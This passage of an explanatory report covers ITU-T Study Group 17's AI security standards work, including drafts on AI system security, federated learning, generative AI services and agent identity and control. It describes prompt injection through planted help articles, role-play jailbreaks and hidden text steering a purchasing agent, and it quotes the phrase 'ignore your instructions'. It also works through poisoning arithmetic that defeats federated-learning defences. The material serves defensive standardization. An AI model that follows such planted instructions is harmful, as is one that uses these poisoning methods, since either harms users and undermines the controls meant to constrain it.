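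In March 2025, one member, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, submitted the *Proposal to initiate a new work item* (ITU, 2025) for a supplement on AI security strategies and existing standards. SG17 registered the work on 17 April, the last day of its meeting.

The emphasis then shifted to AI agents. On 11 July 2025, during the AI for Good summit in Geneva, SG17 held a workshop called "Challenging the status quo of AI security". It covered the security of agents, whether people can trust them, and how to give them digital identities. In a letter to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core standards, SG17 said that agentic AI had emerged as a topic only since December 2024. The letter, ITU's *LS on SG17 AI For Good AI Security Workshop Report and Presentations* (2025), also describes the workshop report as a direct contribution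 to the strategy.

SG17 agreed the finished strategy, XSTR.AISec, as a technical report in December 2025 and closed the correspondence group at the same meeting. The outline in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* mentions objectives, strategic directions with practical actions, and recommendations for SG17. Only ITU account holders can read the agreed text, so outsiders cannot check which recommendations SG17 adopted or whether a new Question was among them. The meeting summary calls the report a "strategy", but the entry for the restricted file is headed *Artificial intelligence security standardization overview* (ITU, 2025).

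SG17's stated aim also changed. In the terms of reference of April 2025, it was to become "a central contributor" to AI security standards within ITU-T. By 30 January 2026, when SG17 sent the IETF the *LS on the progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (ITU, 2026), the aim was to become the lead study group for the subject. The letter still called the strategy a draft and invited comments by 9 March, although SG17 had agreed the report seven weeks before.

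The title of lead study group would bring limited power. According to ITU's *Draft report of the meeting of WP2/TSAG* (2026), TSAG discussed the role during the same week in January and concluded that a lead group coordinates the others but has no authority over them, and that every group may write Recommendations within its own scope.

The participants also considered making SG17 the lead group on trust, a related subject, but could not agree. Study Group 20, which works on the Internet of things, had objected. SG17 was given the task of coordinating the discussion on trust, while Study Groups 13 and 20 kept the right to develop their own texts. A lead role in AI security would also leave other groups free to write about it.

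### The creation of Question 16/17

The new Question needed three decisions. SG17 agreed its text at the meeting of 3–11 December 2025, and TSAG adopted it at the meeting of 26–30 January 2026. The ITU then began consulting Member States on 3 February. In a circular of 27 April, ITU (2026) announced that every reply had been favourable and that the Question counted as approved. The circular does not give the number of replies.

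Revised versions of Questions 7/17 and 10/17 went through the same consultation procedure at the same time, so the consultation is not a sign that governments found AI security unusually sensitive.

The initiative seems to have come more from SG17 and its members than from the ITU's governing conferences. The mandate of Question 16/17 cites neither the 2024 assembly nor Resolution 214, whereas the mandate of Question 10/17, on digital identity, cites an instruction from that assembly. ITU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) security*, the unit's page in the work programme, lists two former convenors of the strategy group: Xiongwei Jia, one of the three co-rapporteurs who lead the work, and Naying Hu, an associate rapporteur.

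The mandate is broader than the 2022 report in most respects. Its 13 subjects of study, each with a matching task, include AI agents, robots, marketplaces for models, and toolkits for assessing and certifying security. It divides the life cycle into six stages instead of four: design, training, evaluation, deployment, operation and retirement. Training and evaluation are now separate stages, which makes it easier to specify when to apply controls against data poisoning and when to test for it.

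However, the mandate no longer uses the words "fairness" and "explainability". It keeps looser terms such as "trustworthiness" and "user confidence", which leave SG17 room to return to those subjects, but it treats safeguards as a result of security, dependability and risk management.

The unit shares AI security with other Questions. Its first subject excludes risks specific to big data, cloud computing, identity management, communication networks and distributed ledgers (the technology behind blockchains), which other Questions cover. Question 10/17 covers the identity of AI agents, and Question 7/17 remains responsible for the security of agents in applications such as online shopping and digital finance.

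### Four dimensions of AI security

When SG17 registered its strategy report in April 2025, it used two categories, which the summary in ITU's *Artificial intelligence security standardization strategies* (2025) calls "Security for AI" and "Security by AI". The mandate of Question 16/17 has four dimensions. SG17 does not label its work items by dimension, so this section assigns the examples below to dimensions based on their titles.

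*Security of AI* means protecting AI systems from attacks such as model poisoning and from unauthorized access. The work item X.sg-rag is one example. It covers the document-retrieval design that the reseller exploited in the telephone operator's assistant.

*Security through AI* means using AI as a defence, for instance to detect intrusions or assess risks. The technical report XSTR.AIS-IMT2030 is to examine the benefits and difficulties of doing this in sixth-generation mobile networks, which the ITU calls IMT-2030.

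*Security against AI misuse and abuse* concerns people who use AI to attack others. The AI system may be working as its developer intended, as when a criminal asks a language model to write a convincing phishing email. This category includes XSTR.OCC-LLM, an assessment of what language models can do in cyberattacks.

*Security in AI-enabled applications* covers the risks of building AI into an industry's services. X.srm-AIphs deals with public health services that use AI agents. For example, an agent that arranges vaccinations might hold medical records and be able to cancel appointments, so an attack could harm patients as well as expose data.

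The dimensions overlap. A bank's fraud filter is security through AI, but protecting it from adversarial examples is security of AI, and the fraudster may have used another model to generate those examples. The categories help identify neglected subjects, but they do not determine which Question does the work. Of the four examples, only X.sg-rag and XSTR.OCC-LLM belong to Question 16/17. Question 2/17 handles the report on mobile networks, and Question 7/17 handles the text on health services.

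### How fast the work has grown

The table counts new work items whose titles name AI, an AI technique or an AI product. The titles come from the annexes to the ITU's meeting summaries, which list every new item. The ITU publishes no separate count of AI work items.

| Meeting | New work items | On AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2024 | 54 | 5 | 9% |
| September 2024 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
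| April 2025 | 40 | 11 | 28% |
| December 2025 | 55 | 16 | 29% |
| June 2026 | 71 | 32 | 45% |

A few titles are ambiguous. For example, "intelligent customer services" almost certainly involve AI, but the title does not include the term. Including two such items in each of the last two rounds raises the counts to 18 and 34. With or without them, the number of new AI items roughly doubled between December and June.

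The 71 items of June 2026 include 20 that SG17 had provisionally agreed in the week of 30 March to 2 April, so adding the two figures would count those 20 twice. Thirteen of the 20 are on AI. At least one other item, X.AIssc-sm on supply chains for AI systems, was not entirely new in June, since the ITU's circular on the Questions lists it among the texts under development in December.

Of the 71 items, 18 went to Question 16/17, and all 18 were on AI. ITU's summary of the spring meetings lists nine of them under Question 7/17, and SG17 moved those nine once the new Question was in place, so the figure of 18 overstates how much work the new Question started. The other 14 AI items from June went to five older Questions: four each to 7/17 and 10/17, three to 8/17, two to 2/17 and one to 6/17.

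ITU's December summary also misleadingly gives the number of texts consented under the faster approval process as "132", including "110" new ones. The annex lists 13, of which 11 are new and 2 revised. Both figures in the summary look like editing errors, left when 12 was changed to 13 and 10 to 11.

New work items show what SG17 plans to write, but it has finished far fewer Recommendations on AI. Of the ten Recommendations it approved under the slower process in December 2025, one has machine learning in its title (X.1753). None of the ten it approved in June 2026 mentions AI. Four AI drafts reached determination, the stage before governments decide, in the spring and summer of 2026.

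The time to get that far varies widely. In March 2024, SG17 opened a draft on federated machine learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data. It determined the draft 27 months later, as X.2212. A draft on using AI to check apps against their privacy policies, X.2214, took about a year. Technical reports can be faster still. SG17 opened one on security benchmarks for foundation models in December 2025 and agreed it the following June.

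If the June 2026 items take as long as these two drafts did, they will reach determination between mid-2027 and autumn 2028. They will also have to share less meeting time. In June, SG17 accepted 71 of the 78 proposed items, a higher proportion than in December, but held only 140 or 126 sessions (ITU's summary gives both figures), down from 195 in December.

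## What do Study Group 17's AI security texts require?

At the end of November 2026, only one of SG17's six main AI texts was in force, and it covers the use of machine learning to protect data. Governments had not yet decided on four drafts, including the one on the security of AI systems in general. The sixth text, on digital watermarking, failed to win approval in June.

| Text | Subject | Intended users | Kind of text | Status in late November 2026 |
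|---|---|---|---|---|
| X.2211 | Security of AI systems | Organizations involved in any stage of a system's life | Requirements | Determined, awaiting a decision |
| X.2212 | Federated machine learning | Organizations that train a model together | Requirements and measures | Determined, awaiting a decision |
| X.2213 | Generative AI services | Companies that run such services | Guidelines | Determined, awaiting a decision |
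| X.2214 | Checking apps against their privacy policies | App stores and app users | Reference architecture | Determined, awaiting a decision |
| X.1753 | Machine learning used to secure data | Operators of big data infrastructure | Guidelines | In force since 11 December 2025 |
| X.2210 | Digital watermarking | Organizations that deploy watermarks | Guidelines | Not approved on 10 June 2026 |

ITU's list of drafts in the traditional approval process gives 10 June 2026 as the date when SG17 determined all four pending drafts. For two of them, X.2213 and X.2214, ITU's summary of the June meeting instead gives 2 April, at a working party meeting. The difference has no practical effect, because ITU's *Member State consultation on Determined draft Recommendations* (2026) covers all four in a single consultation.

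ITU's *Circulars* list, updated on 26 November, contains no notice of a decision on the four texts. A decision will probably come at SG17's next full plenary, on 20–29 January 2027. The group also planned an online plenary for 9 December, but only to finish its letters to TSAG.

Only account holders can read the determined text of X.2211 (ITU, 2026), and the same restriction applies to X.2212 and X.2213. The descriptions below are therefore based on public summaries and, for X.2211, on slides about an early draft.

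### X.2211: requirements for the whole life of an AI system

X.2211 is the broadest of the drafts. According to ITU's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2026), it identifies threats throughout an AI system's life and sets detailed requirements to address them, building on ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091. Its supporters are all Korean: the government, Soonchunhyang University, the research institute ETRI and the internet security agency KISA.

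The draft divides a system's life into six stages. In *Security requirements for AI systems*, Park (2024) presented an early version of the draft at SG17's February 2024 workshop on generative AI and assigned each requirement to a role, such as management or developers. The 2026 summary has the same six stages, although SG17 may have changed the individual requirements since the workshop.

The table matches Park's requirements to typical threats. Where a requirement does not specify an attack, the example comes from the mobile operator's customer-service assistant.

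| Stage | Example of a threat | Requirement in the 2024 draft | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Nobody considers that resellers' help articles could contain instructions | Identify threats across the whole life cycle and put measures in place (required) | Management |
| Data preparation | An attacker poisons or steals the training data | Find abnormal data, prepare countermeasures and protect the dataset (required) | Data scientists and engineers |
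| Model design | The assistant can change a tariff without a confirmation step | Identify weaknesses inherent in the design and choose countermeasures (recommended) | Model architects |
| Training and development | A competitor copies the model, or an open-source library has a flaw | Check libraries, and apply defences against model extraction and adversarial examples (required) | Developers |
| Deployment | The administration page has the password "123456" | Run a continuous risk management process (recommended) | System operators |
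| Operation, monitoring and maintenance | Users with genuine accounts submit misleading ratings, and the assistant learns from them | Monitor the data and models of systems that keep learning, and define what to log (recommended) | System operators |

In ITU texts, an organization normally has to meet everything marked "required" before it can claim conformity, but it can skip anything marked "recommended". In Park's version, most of the requirements apply to the people who prepare data and train models, while the people who run the finished system get mainly recommendations. One of the few requirements for service operators is to tell users what the service is for and how its decisions affect them, which is useful but will not stop an attacker.

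The mobile operator would still have the stricter duties even if it bought its model from a developer. It trains the model further on past conversations, so it also acts as data scientist and developer, and the requirements for those stages would apply to its own training data.

Several requirements leave the method entirely to the organization. For example, data scientists must identify abnormal data "by checking whether the data is normal or abnormal". This requirement does not define "abnormal", so the operator could meet it with a sophisticated statistical test or a quick look at a spreadsheet. Misleading ratings from genuine subscribers might pass either check.

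Park's slides list 13 threats, followed by an ellipsis. The list includes poisoning, model extraction and two ways of inferring private data, but not prompt injection. Like SG17's 2022 report, it also includes biased and unexplainable algorithms, which are not attacks.

The six stages also include nothing like the retirement stage in the mandate of Question 16/17 or "abandonment and destruction" in the 2022 report. If the operator replaces its assistant, the old model and years of recorded conversations may remain on a rented server. The full text of X.2211 may cover this under maintenance, but the list of stages does not indicate this.

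### X.2212: training a model without pooling the data

ITU's *Security requirements and measures of federated machine learning* (2026) describes X.2212 as an analysis of the threats to federated machine learning, with requirements and measures to counter them. China Unicom, China Telecom and the equipment maker China Information Communication Technologies Group support the draft.

Suppose that ten mobile operators want a model that recognizes fraudulent calls but may not show one another their customers' call records. They appoint a company to run a central server, and each operator becomes a "client" of it. Training then proceeds in rounds:

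1. The server sends the current model to all ten clients.
2. Each client trains its copy briefly on its own call records.
3. Each client sends back an update, a list that shows how far the training moved each of the model's parameters.
4. The server averages the ten updates, adds the result to the model and starts the next round.

For a single parameter *w*, with updates *u*₁ to *u*₁₀, the fourth step is:

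new *w* = old *w* + (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₁₀) / 10

The call records never leave the operators, but the server has to accept updates that it cannot check against any data.

### How one client can cancel the work of nine

A real model may have millions of parameters, but this example uses one. Nine honest clients find that the parameter should go up, and each sends +1. The tenth client is an attacker and sends −9. This cancels the other nine updates, so the mean is 0 and the parameter does not change.

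The attacker can also choose the result, because an ordinary mean doesn't limit how much one client can change it. If the nine other clients send +1, the attacker can produce a mean of *t* by sending 10*t* − 9. Sending −19, for example, gives a mean of −1, which moves the whole model in the wrong direction.

Using the median limits the effect of a single extreme update. The server sorts the ten updates from lowest to highest and takes the midpoint of the fifth and sixth. Here one update is −9 and the other nine are +1, so the median is +1, and it would still be +1 if the attacker sent minus one million. With four attackers sending −9, the median remains +1. With five, the fifth value is −9 and the sixth is +1, so the median drops to −4. An attacker who can register extra clients under false names may therefore be able to defeat this protection.

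The median also has a drawback when every operator is honest. Suppose a new kind of fraud has reached only three of the ten operators. Those three send +3 and the other seven send 0. The mean is 0.9, so the model would start to learn about the fraud, but the median is 0, so it learns nothing. The server cannot tell from the numbers alone whether an unusual client is malicious or has data that the others lack.

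Another defence is to cap the updates. If the server limits every value to between −1 and +1, the attacker's −9 becomes −1 and the mean is 0.8. This works less well if the server gives more weight to clients with more data, as many systems do. If each honest operator reports 1,000 records and the attacker falsely reports 9,000, the attacker can send −1, which is within the cap, and bring the weighted mean back to 0.

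X.2212 also covers free-riding, which ITU places in the training stage. A free-rider wants the fraud detector its competitors are training without contributing to it. It might send 0 in every round, which would lower the mean to 0.9 in this example, or send back a slightly altered copy of the previous round's average, which is harder to spot.

### Why secrecy can protect the attacker

The server can take a median of the updates or cap them only if it can read each one individually. This threatens privacy because an update can reveal information about the client's training data. If a client's training strongly changes the parameters associated with one telephone number, the server may be able to infer that the number appears in that client's records.

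*Secure aggregation* hides the individual updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the server sums the updates. The table shows three clients, A, B and C, of which C is the attacker. The secret numbers are 40 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 25 for B and C.

| Client | True update | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
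|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +40 + 7 | 48 |
| B | +1 | −40 + 25 | −14 |
| C | −2 | −7 − 25 | −34 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is correct, but the three values the server receives look like noise, and their median, −14, is meaningless. Real systems draw the secret numbers from a range so large that a masked value reveals nothing.

With the ten operators, the server would learn only that the updates add up to 0. Nine clients at +1 and one at −9 give that total, but so do ten clients at 0, or five at +1 and five at −1. The server therefore cannot see the attacker's update any more than it can see anyone else's.

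One compromise is for the server to divide the ten clients into five pairs, use secure aggregation within each pair, and take the median of the five averages. The attacker's pair would average (1 − 9) / 2 = −4 and the other four +1, so the median would be +1. But if one client in a pair secretly worked with the server, they could subtract that client's update from the pair's total and recover the other client's update. A second compromise is for each client to attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update lies within the cap. The proof takes extra computing time and does not stop a client from sending a harmful value inside the cap. A third is to run the median inside protected hardware that even the server's owner cannot inspect, but then everyone has to trust the hardware's maker.

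According to ITU's public summary, shared parameters and aggregation give attackers new opportunities. The summary mentions neither the median nor secure aggregation, so the operators cannot tell from it which protection X.2212 would favour. If the final text requires both secret updates and a check on each update, it will need to name a technique that provides both, because the simple versions of the two do not work together.

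### X.2213: guidelines for generative AI services

Of the four pending drafts, X.2213 best fits the mobile operator's assistant. It addresses companies that run services built on generative AI, and it is the only one whose public summary mentions prompt injection. It belongs to Question 7/17, the unit for application security. China, Alibaba, China Unicom and Soonchunhyang University support it.

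ITU's *Security guidelines for generative artificial intelligence application service* (2026) divides the risks into those common to all AI systems, such as threats to data and models, and those specific to generative services. It names five of the specific kind. All of them could affect the assistant:

- **Prompt injection.** A reseller hides instructions in a help article, and the assistant follows them.
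- **Jailbreaking.** A subscriber talks the assistant into breaking its own rules, for example by asking it to play a character who gives everyone a discount. Here the attacker is the user, whereas in the reseller's attack the user is the victim.
- **Hallucinations.** The assistant invents a roaming offer that does not exist.
- **API attacks.** An API is the interface through which other programs use a service. With a stolen access key, an attacker could send requests straight to the model and bypass the filters in the operator's app.
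- **Supply chain attacks.** Someone tampers with the model or a software library before it reaches the operator.

Models can hallucinate without being attacked, but attackers can exploit the results. For example, programming assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and a criminal can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for developers to install it.

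The word "guidelines" in X.2213's title suggests a less strict text than X.2211, though according to the summary the guidelines "should be implemented". The summary does not list them. The operator most needs to know whether X.2213 covers only filtering suspicious text or also limiting what the assistant can do once a filter has failed, for example with a confirmation screen, because a filter might catch the phrase "ignore your instructions" but miss the same request in another language.

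### X.2214 and X.1753: AI as a security tool

SG17 classes these two texts as security through AI. X.2214 describes a system that checks whether an app follows its privacy policy when handling personal data. ITU's *Reference architecture for artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted analysis* (2026) lists two groups of users: app stores, which could check apps automatically, and individuals, who could get a quick summary of a long policy and find out whether the app follows it. The supporters include China's industry ministry, the phone maker vivo and Broadcom Europe.

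Suppose a weather app's policy says it uses location data only for forecasts. A language model extracts that statement from the policy, while other software monitors what the app sends. If the app sends the user's location to an advertising company, the system reports a mismatch.

A reference architecture normally defines the parts of a system and the connections between them, so two app stores could both follow it and still reach different verdicts on the same app because one uses a better model. The check also measures consistency rather than good privacy, so an app whose policy allows it to share "any data with any partner" would pass easily. A language model may read the policy, so a dishonest developer could hide instructions to the checker in the text. X.2214 would therefore need some of the protection that X.2213 is meant to provide.

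X.1753 is the text already in force. ITU's *Guidelines for data security using machine learning in big data infrastructure* (2025) describes it as an analysis of threats to large data systems, with guidelines on where machine learning can help counter them. The threats arise when an organization collects, stores, processes or manages data. China Telecom and China Unicom supported the work, according to ITU's work programme.

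A typical use of machine learning is to learn normal behaviour and flag anything unusual. If an employee who usually opens 200 customer records a day suddenly downloads 50,000, the system can block the account before the data leaves the company. Fixed rules can also catch a case this obvious, but machine learning is more useful when normal behaviour varies a lot between employees and nobody could write a rule for each of them.

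ITU's summary goes further and calls machine learning "a necessary technology" for big data infrastructure. That is a strong claim, because rare attacks are hard to find even with a good detector. If a system has one million accesses a day and ten are malicious, a detector that catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which only nine are real. Staff who have to check about 1,000 false alerts a day may start to ignore all alerts, including the real ones.

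An employee could also increase the downloads gradually, so that the detector learns to treat them as normal. This is a form of data poisoning, and X.2211 covers protection against it. X.1753 is a standard for using machine learning as a security tool, so a company that cites it may still have a tool that is not itself secure.

### X.2210: the watermarking draft that failed

A digital watermark is a pattern in a file that people usually cannot see or hear but software can detect. A film studio could send each of 50 reviewers a copy with a different mark. If one of the copies appeared online, the mark would show which reviewer had received it. A watermark can also show that a generative AI model produced an image.

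X.2210 was meant to help organizations choose and use such techniques. ITU's *Implementation guidelines for digital watermarking* (2025) lists Alibaba, Ant Group and China Mobile as supporters. SG17 determined the draft in December 2025, and ITU's *TSB Circular 104* (2026) asked governments to say by 20 May whether the group could consider it and ten other drafts for approval.

On 10 June SG17 approved the other ten. ITU's official notice, *TSB Circular 142* (2026), marks X.2210 "Not approved". Neither the notice nor ITU's summary of the meeting gives a reason. Failing to approve a draft is unusual for SG17, which had approved every draft up for decision at its December meeting.

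The dates suggest that the problem arose at the meeting. ITU's *6th Revised baseline text for X.2210 (ex X.ig-dw)* (2026) was posted on 31 May, the day before the meeting opened, and new versions followed on 4 and 5 June, so the editors were evidently still trying to settle the wording. SG17 could not have put the draft to a decision in June if it had missed the 70% threshold in the consultation, yet the notice lists it among the plenary's decisions. Most likely, at least one government objected or the group could not agree on a text in time.

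Any explanation for the objection is a guess. It may have concerned rules on content, which Resolution 130 leaves to governments. Or it may have been technical, since the draft covered images, video, audio, documents, web pages, databases and AI-generated content, and a method that survives video compression may not work on a table of numbers.

By late October, X.2210 was not on ITU's list of drafts under approval or its list of approved texts. SG17 would apparently have to determine a new version and consult governments again before X.2210 could become a Recommendation.

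## How would Study Group 17 identify AI agents and limit what they may do?

SG17 is working on two kinds of protection for AI agents. One would give each agent a verifiable identity that shows whom it acts for. The other, a "trust control plane", would check an agent's actions while it works and could stop them. Both are at an early stage. ITU-T's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) lists 25 work items on agents as of June 2026, none of them finished.

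A service that receives a request from an agent needs to know which agent it is, whom it acts for, what that person or organization authorized, and who is responsible for the result. Ordinary logins and access tokens establish this fairly well within one company, but much less well when one agent passes a job to another company's agent.

### A purchase through three agents

*Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management* (Fayad, 2026) describes a chain from a user to an assistant, then to a procurement agent, then to a supplier's agent. Suppose Ana, an office manager, wants ten desk chairs by Friday for at most €3,000. A different company runs each of the three agents.

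1. **Ana logs in to her assistant.** She uses a password and a code from her phone, so the assistant's provider can be fairly sure that the instructions come from her.
2. **Ana gives the assistant access to her firm's purchasing account.** If she handed over her password, the assistant could do everything she can. With OAuth, a widely used standard for this purpose, she approves the access on a screen and the account's provider issues an access token, which works like a temporary key. The token typically carries a broad permission such as "place orders", with no mention of chairs or €3,000.
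3. **The assistant passes the job to the procurement agent.** If it forwards an ordinary token, the procurement agent can use it as though it were the assistant, and the log will name the wrong agent. If the procurement agent uses its own account instead, its login doesn't show that it is working for Ana.
4. **The procurement agent contacts the shop's sales agent.** A certificate can prove that the message comes from the procurement company, but not that Ana's firm has agreed to pay.
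5. **The sales agent offers twelve chairs for €3,400, and the procurement agent accepts.** The shop has no means of seeing Ana's limit.
6. **Ana cancels.** Her provider revokes the token, but many services accept a token until it expires without checking back with the issuer. An agent further down the chain might still place an order an hour later.

When the chairs arrive, Ana's firm refuses to pay. Each company's log shows a correctly authenticated message from the company before it, but no log contains the whole chain.

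Extensions to OAuth already fix parts of this. One, published in 2023, lets a token carry details such as a maximum amount. Another, from 2020, lets the procurement agent exchange the assistant's token for a new one that names both Ana and itself. That token can also list the earlier agents in the chain, but under the standard, services must ignore them when deciding whether to grant access. The list can help an investigator afterwards, but the shop cannot use it to refuse orders that have passed through an unknown agent. The shop also has to trust the server that issued the token.

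Fayad's slides list delegation over several steps and the origin of agents as gaps in OAuth. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) goes further and calls OAuth and two related login standards "fundamentally inadequate" for systems of many agents. That seems too strong for agents that stay inside one company, which can run a single token server and make its own rules. According to ITU, speakers at SG17's July 2025 workshop also distinguished company systems from the open web and warned against using one solution for both.

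### The identity drafts

Question 10/17, SG17's identity management unit, handles most of the group's work on agent identity. The central draft is X.aiidm, which ITU-T's *Canonical agentic AI identity data model* (2026) describes as a shared basis for information about an agent's intent, capabilities, degree of autonomy and delegated authority. Canada is the only listed supporter, and SG17 plans to finish the draft in June 2027.

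A data model defines which facts a record contains and what each one means. In Ana's purchase, the record might list the procurement agent, the company that runs it, the underlying model, Ana's firm as the customer, and the spending limit. The definitions matter because Ana's firm might count delivery and tax toward the €3,000 limit while the shop does not. Both could then follow the same signed record and still end up in a dispute.

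The "intent" in such a record may not match what the agent does. A company can sign a declaration that its agent only buys furniture, but, as with a signed model file, the signature proves where the declaration came from, not how the agent behaves.

The second draft, X.dpidm-aAI, covers terminology and design guidelines. ITU-T's *Terminology and design guidelines for Agentic AI identity management* (2025) lists Thales, NEC and the Korean agency KISA among the draft's supporters. The draft's target date is December 2027, six months after the data model's, although the data model would presumably use its terms.

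The terminology is far from settled. Comparin (2026), in *Defining the layered identity management model for agentic AI*, calls it a "hot debate" whether an agent is a workload, meaning a running program like any other. Comparin, one of the draft's editors, proposes four kinds of identity that one agent can have at the same time:

| Kind of identity | What it identifies | The procurement agent's version |
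|---|---|---|
| Protocol | A software client within one protocol | Its client number in the shop's login system |
| Logical | The agent as a lasting entity, wherever it runs | A permanent name in a directory of agents |
| Service | An address that others can reach on the network | The address to which Ana's assistant sends the job |
| Workload | A running copy of the program, or a group of copies | The copy that handles Ana's order |

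The distinction matters when the procurement company needs to block its agent. If the company runs 40 copies and an attacker takes over one, the company will want to block that copy without shutting down the other 39. If the whole product is faulty, the company will want to block the logical identity instead.

None of the four identifies who has to pay for the chairs. Comparin's slides place the word "accountability", with a question mark, beside all four. Fayad's six-layer model comes closer to identifying who pays, because it adds the responsible human, the organization behind the agent, the limits of the delegated authority, and a record of each transaction.

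### Decentralized identity

Another work item applies decentralized identity to agents. In such a system, an organization creates its own identifier and controls the keys behind it, without depending on one central provider. It can also issue *verifiable credentials*, which are signed statements that other parties can check.

Ana's firm could issue a credential that allows the procurement agent to order ten chairs for at most €3,000 until Friday. The agent would show it to the shop, which would look up the firm's public key and check the signature. As with an X.509 certificate, the agent would also sign fresh data to prove that the credential is its own. The shop could check the credential without an account at Ana's firm, and would see immediately that an order for €3,400 exceeded the limit.

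The shop would still need to know that the identifier belongs to Ana's real firm, since a fraudster can also create an identifier. A company register or a bank might vouch for the firm, but the shop then has to trust that issuer. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because the shop has to check whether the firm has withdrawn it. Fayad's slides list changing delegation and large-scale revocation among the gaps in verifiable credentials.

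SG17 opened this work item in June 2026 as X.id-AA-dis, a draft Recommendation. By the end of that month the ITU was calling it XSTR.id-AA-dis, the label for a technical report. The Republic of Korea used the same label in August for ITU-T's *1st baseline text for XSTR.id-AA-dis* (2026). If the document remains a technical report, it will describe a framework but contain no requirements.

A draft called X.AIA-dii-req may set requirements on a related subject, identities that rely on distributed ledgers and have to work across different agents. ITU-T's *Security requirements for DLT-based decentralized identity interoperability across artificial intelligence agents* lists State Grid, China Unicom and ZTE as supporters and December 2028 as the target date. SG17 plans to finish ITU-T's *Globally interoperable digital identity*, a technical report on people, companies and agents, sooner, in January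 2027.

SG17 describes two other planned texts as "normative", although both are technical reports, which are non-normative. XSTR.aam covers signed declarations of an agent's intent and scope, and XSTR.atcp covers the exchange of trust scores between agents. SG17 will have to change either the description or the type of text.

### The trust control plane

Signed permissions limit each agent separately, and better credentials cannot change that. Suppose Ana's assistant asks two procurement agents to look for chairs and gives each a credential to spend up to €3,000. Both can stay within their limits and together spend €6,000. To prevent this, a system outside the two agents has to keep a running total and be able to refuse an order.

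SG17 would use a trust control plane to identify AI agents and limit what they may do. SG17's chair, Arnaud Taddei, compares the amount of work to the development of the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model four decades ago. ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs* also quotes him on the current situation: "We have absolutely no model to secure that in an interoperable manner."

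The OSI model divides network communication into seven layers, from electrical signals at the bottom to applications at the top. Each layer relies on the one below through a fixed interface, so an email program doesn't need to be rewritten for every new kind of cable. For agents, ITU mentions the need for a communication protocol, a security model and an identity model, but its account of the July 2025 workshop does not arrange them in numbered layers. The control plane would work alongside these parts, much as X.805 separates network control from customer traffic.

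The comparison with OSI is awkward for the ITU because most of the industry passed over the OSI protocols and adopted TCP/IP, which the IETF now maintains. OSI's seven layers survived mainly as a way to describe networks, although X.509, from the same family of standards, is still widely used. SG17's model for agents could likewise supply the vocabulary while other organizations write the protocols.

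SG17 has not published a finished design, but ITU-T's terms of reference for a new focus group name the main components. A *decision point* judges whether an action is allowed, and an *enforcement point* carries out the judgement. Applied to Ana's purchase, they might work like this:

1. The procurement agent prepares the order for €3,400.
2. The enforcement point, ordinary software that handles all the agent's orders, holds it back.
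3. It sends the decision point the order, the agent's credentials and the amount already spent.
4. The decision point compares these with Ana's limit. It can allow the order, refuse it or ask Ana.
5. If it asks her, Ana chooses between what the ITU calls a "stop button" and a "let-go button".
6. The enforcement point sends or discards the order and records the result.

The enforcement point would hold back the order whether the agent exceeded the limit through a simple mistake, a hidden instruction from the shop, or some other cause. The confirmation screen for the mobile operator's assistant works on the same principle.

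A harmful order within the limit is harder to stop. If the shop's hidden text causes the agent to buy ten chairs at €290 each when identical ones cost €200 elsewhere, the €2,900 order passes and Ana overpays by €900, even though every check has worked.

The terms of reference propose "behavioural trust signals" for cases that fixed limits miss. The control plane would look for departures from an agent's usual behaviour, much like the anomaly detection that X.1753 covers. If an agent that buys furniture suddenly ordered gift cards, for example, the control plane could reduce its permissions. But a new agent has no history to compare against, and a compromised one could behave normally until it handles a valuable order.

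Asking a person to approve more actions would help with some of these cases, but it takes time. If an agent carries out 400 actions a day and Ana needs 15 seconds to check each, she will spend 100 minutes a day on approvals and will probably start approving actions without reading them. The terms of reference call for human control that does not become "operationally prohibitive at scale". Ana's firm would have to choose which actions need approval, such as payments to new suppliers.

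Controlling agents across different companies is the hardest part. Ana's firm can require its own assistant to go through an enforcement point, but it has no power over the shop's agent. Two control planes could follow a simple rule that lets either one refuse an order. That rule no longer helps once the shop has taken the payment and sent the chairs, because Ana then needs a refund.

Several drafts in Question 16/17 address parts of this problem. X.S-AIAI is to define a standard workflow for an agent that calls other agents or tools. X.aaia-sec covers the security of an agent when it starts, while it runs, and while it is being observed. The technical report XSTR.magAI-behavior covers agents that pursue several objectives at once and may behave in unplanned ways.

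### The Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI

The terms of reference belong to FG-TIDA, a new focus group that the ITU launched in Geneva on 9 July 2026. ITU focus groups explore a subject before formal standardization starts. They can publish reports and specifications, but these are not Recommendations, so SG17 would still have to develop and approve any resulting standard. According to the ITU's joining instructions, anyone from an ITU member country can take part free of charge, including people from outside the ITU.

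The mandate covers identity and trust for humans and agents, because agents act for humans and use services designed for humans. In its launch announcement, ITU (2026) promised common definitions, reference architectures, trust frameworks, ways to make credentials work across systems, security benchmarks and a roadmap for future standards.

The annex to the terms of reference suggests more specific projects. One would define the properties of a "delegation artefact", a record of who gave which authority to whom. In Ana's purchase, this would be the credential with her limit. Others would examine agent payments, including schemes from Visa and Mastercard, and how X.509 might change to suit agents. The group may also look for security gaps in existing open-source agents, which would help check whether the architectures fit the software people run.

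The terms exclude AI governance, the content of national digital IDs and "agentic AI protocols". The last exclusion seems to conflict with the annex, which proposes an architecture of the "components and protocols" needed to enforce decisions. Most likely, the group is allowed to work on messages inside the control plane but not on the general protocols that agents use to communicate with one another and use tools. This distinction will be hard to maintain because an enforcement point has to interpret an agent's message before holding it back.

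The co-chairs and vice-chairs all come from industry. The co-chairs are Debora Comparin of Thales and Amir Banifatemi, who represents Cognizant in the United Kingdom. The vice-chairs are Liangliang Zhang of Huawei and Sounil Yu of the US company Knostic.

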